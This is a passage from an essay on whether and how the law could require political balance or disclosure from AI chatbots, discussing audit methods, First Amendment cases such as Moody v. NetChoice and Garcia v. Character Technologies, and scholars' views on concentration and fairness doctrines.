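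Many audits use the API rather than the app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven systems through both. Answers through the API were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. The questions weren't about political slant, but the result lends some support to a common objection from AI companies. OpenAI said that Convovo's API test didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT, and Anthropic said much the same about the Post's test.

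Testing the app is slower. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, and at that rate 780 questions take about 16 hours. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) also points out that companies often update their models without announcing it, so an audit in September might not describe the chatbot people use in November.

A regulator that could demand training records would avoid much of this guesswork, as New York's attorney general did by obtaining emails about payola. It shouldn't need users' conversations with the chatbot, which would give the government a record of many people's political opinions.

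### Whether the owner has a right to steer

In the United States, any of these rules might have to survive a First Amendment challenge, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. The most important precedent, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a company expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own standards, and that a state may not interfere to advance "its own vision of ideological balance".

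This is a serious obstacle to a balance duty for chatbots. But the majority left open the question of feeds that respond only to what users do, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that a company always expresses itself when it leaves the decisions to AI.

A trial court dealt with chatbots directly in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by a mother whose teenage son killed himself after talking to a Character.AI chatbot. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway in Florida refused to dismiss the suit on free speech grounds, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, as quoted in FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which courts protect, but she wasn't convinced that people speak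 through a chatbot in the way they speak through a video game character, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert.

The mother's lawyers cited an old case about Blackie, a talking cat, to argue that only people have free speech rights, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Conway's ruling was narrower than some headlines implied. She let the company rely on its users' First Amendment rights but left open whether the chatbot's output was speech, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

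Later cases have not resolved the question. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose ruled that the First Amendment protects social media companies when they block speech but not when they recommend it, according to *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a Techdirt article strongly critical of the decision. A chatbot that composes its own answers fits neither category well. In another federal court, a widow is suing OpenAI, saying ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. She argues that free speech can't protect the company, as Law360 reports in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

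Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that chatbot output is speech and that letting the government decide what chatbots may say would be clearly worse. Peters, in *Machine Manipulation*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about social media feeds. He thinks a company that hands editorial decisions to AI deserves less protection, because it has given up control of them and AI can manipulate users. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at EPIC, took a middle position at a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026), saying that some, but not all, of what developers do is expressive.

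Peters's argument about control implies that an owner who deliberately trains a chatbot to oppose the tax in the referendum may have a stronger claim to protection than a company whose chatbot picked up its slant by accident. The owner is expressing an opinion through the chatbot, much as a newspaper owner does through an editorial. The law can more easily target the secrecy, because a disclosure rule would not restrict the opinion itself. But a statement such as "this chatbot opposes the tax" is more open to dispute than a sponsor's name, so courts might treat a rule requiring it less leniently than other disclosure rules.

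### Concentration in place of scarcity

The scarcity rationale can't support a balance duty for chatbots, because they don't need broadcast frequencies. But a few companies' chatbots serve most users, and a legislator might cite this concentration as a new reason for the duty.

The Supreme Court has rejected a version of the argument. In *Tornillo*, Peters recounts, supporters of Florida's right-of-reply law said that a few owners controlled the press and could manipulate public opinion, but the justices unanimously struck the law down. In 1994 the Court declined to apply the scarcity rationale to cable television. It later upheld a rule that made cable companies carry local stations, partly because each company controlled the line into its subscribers' homes. That rule applied regardless of what the stations said, whereas a balance duty depends on the content of the chatbot's answers.

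Chatbot companies have less control over their customers than cable companies did, since a user can switch in a minute. But someone who hasn't noticed a slant has no reason to switch, and competition won't help if all the chatbots lean the same way. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. In the Post's test, even Grok gave only left-leaning arguments more often than it gave only right-leaning ones, but in Convovo's test, Grok and GPT chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races. Hall, in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, thinks the result could be either healthy competition between models with different views or a media system controlled by billionaires.

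Philip Napoli proposed another basis for public duties in *User Data as Public Resource* (2019). He argued that the combined data of millions of users belongs in some sense to the public, as the airwaves do, so companies that profit from it should accept obligations in return. The same argument could apply to AI companies that train models on what people write. The comparison with broadcasting is imperfect, because a broadcast licence grants exclusive use of a frequency, which the state enforces, and AI companies receive no such right to the public's writing.

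In *Fairness Doctrine 2.0* (2018), Jayne uses the history to warn that a fairness doctrine for the internet would chill speech, cause endless litigation and be too difficult to apply fairly. He also shows that demands for government to referee the internet came first mainly from liberals and then from conservatives who believed technology companies were censoring them. Jayne worked at the Mercatus Center, which generally favours less regulation, and he was predicting the effects of a rule that nobody had tried.

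His worry about administration applies less to chatbots than to websites, because a regulator could audit five companies instead of millions of publishers. But having so few companies to regulate would also make the power easier to abuse. In the 1960s Democrats had to pressure radio stations one by one, whereas an official who could declare a chatbot unbalanced would need to threaten only a handful of companies.
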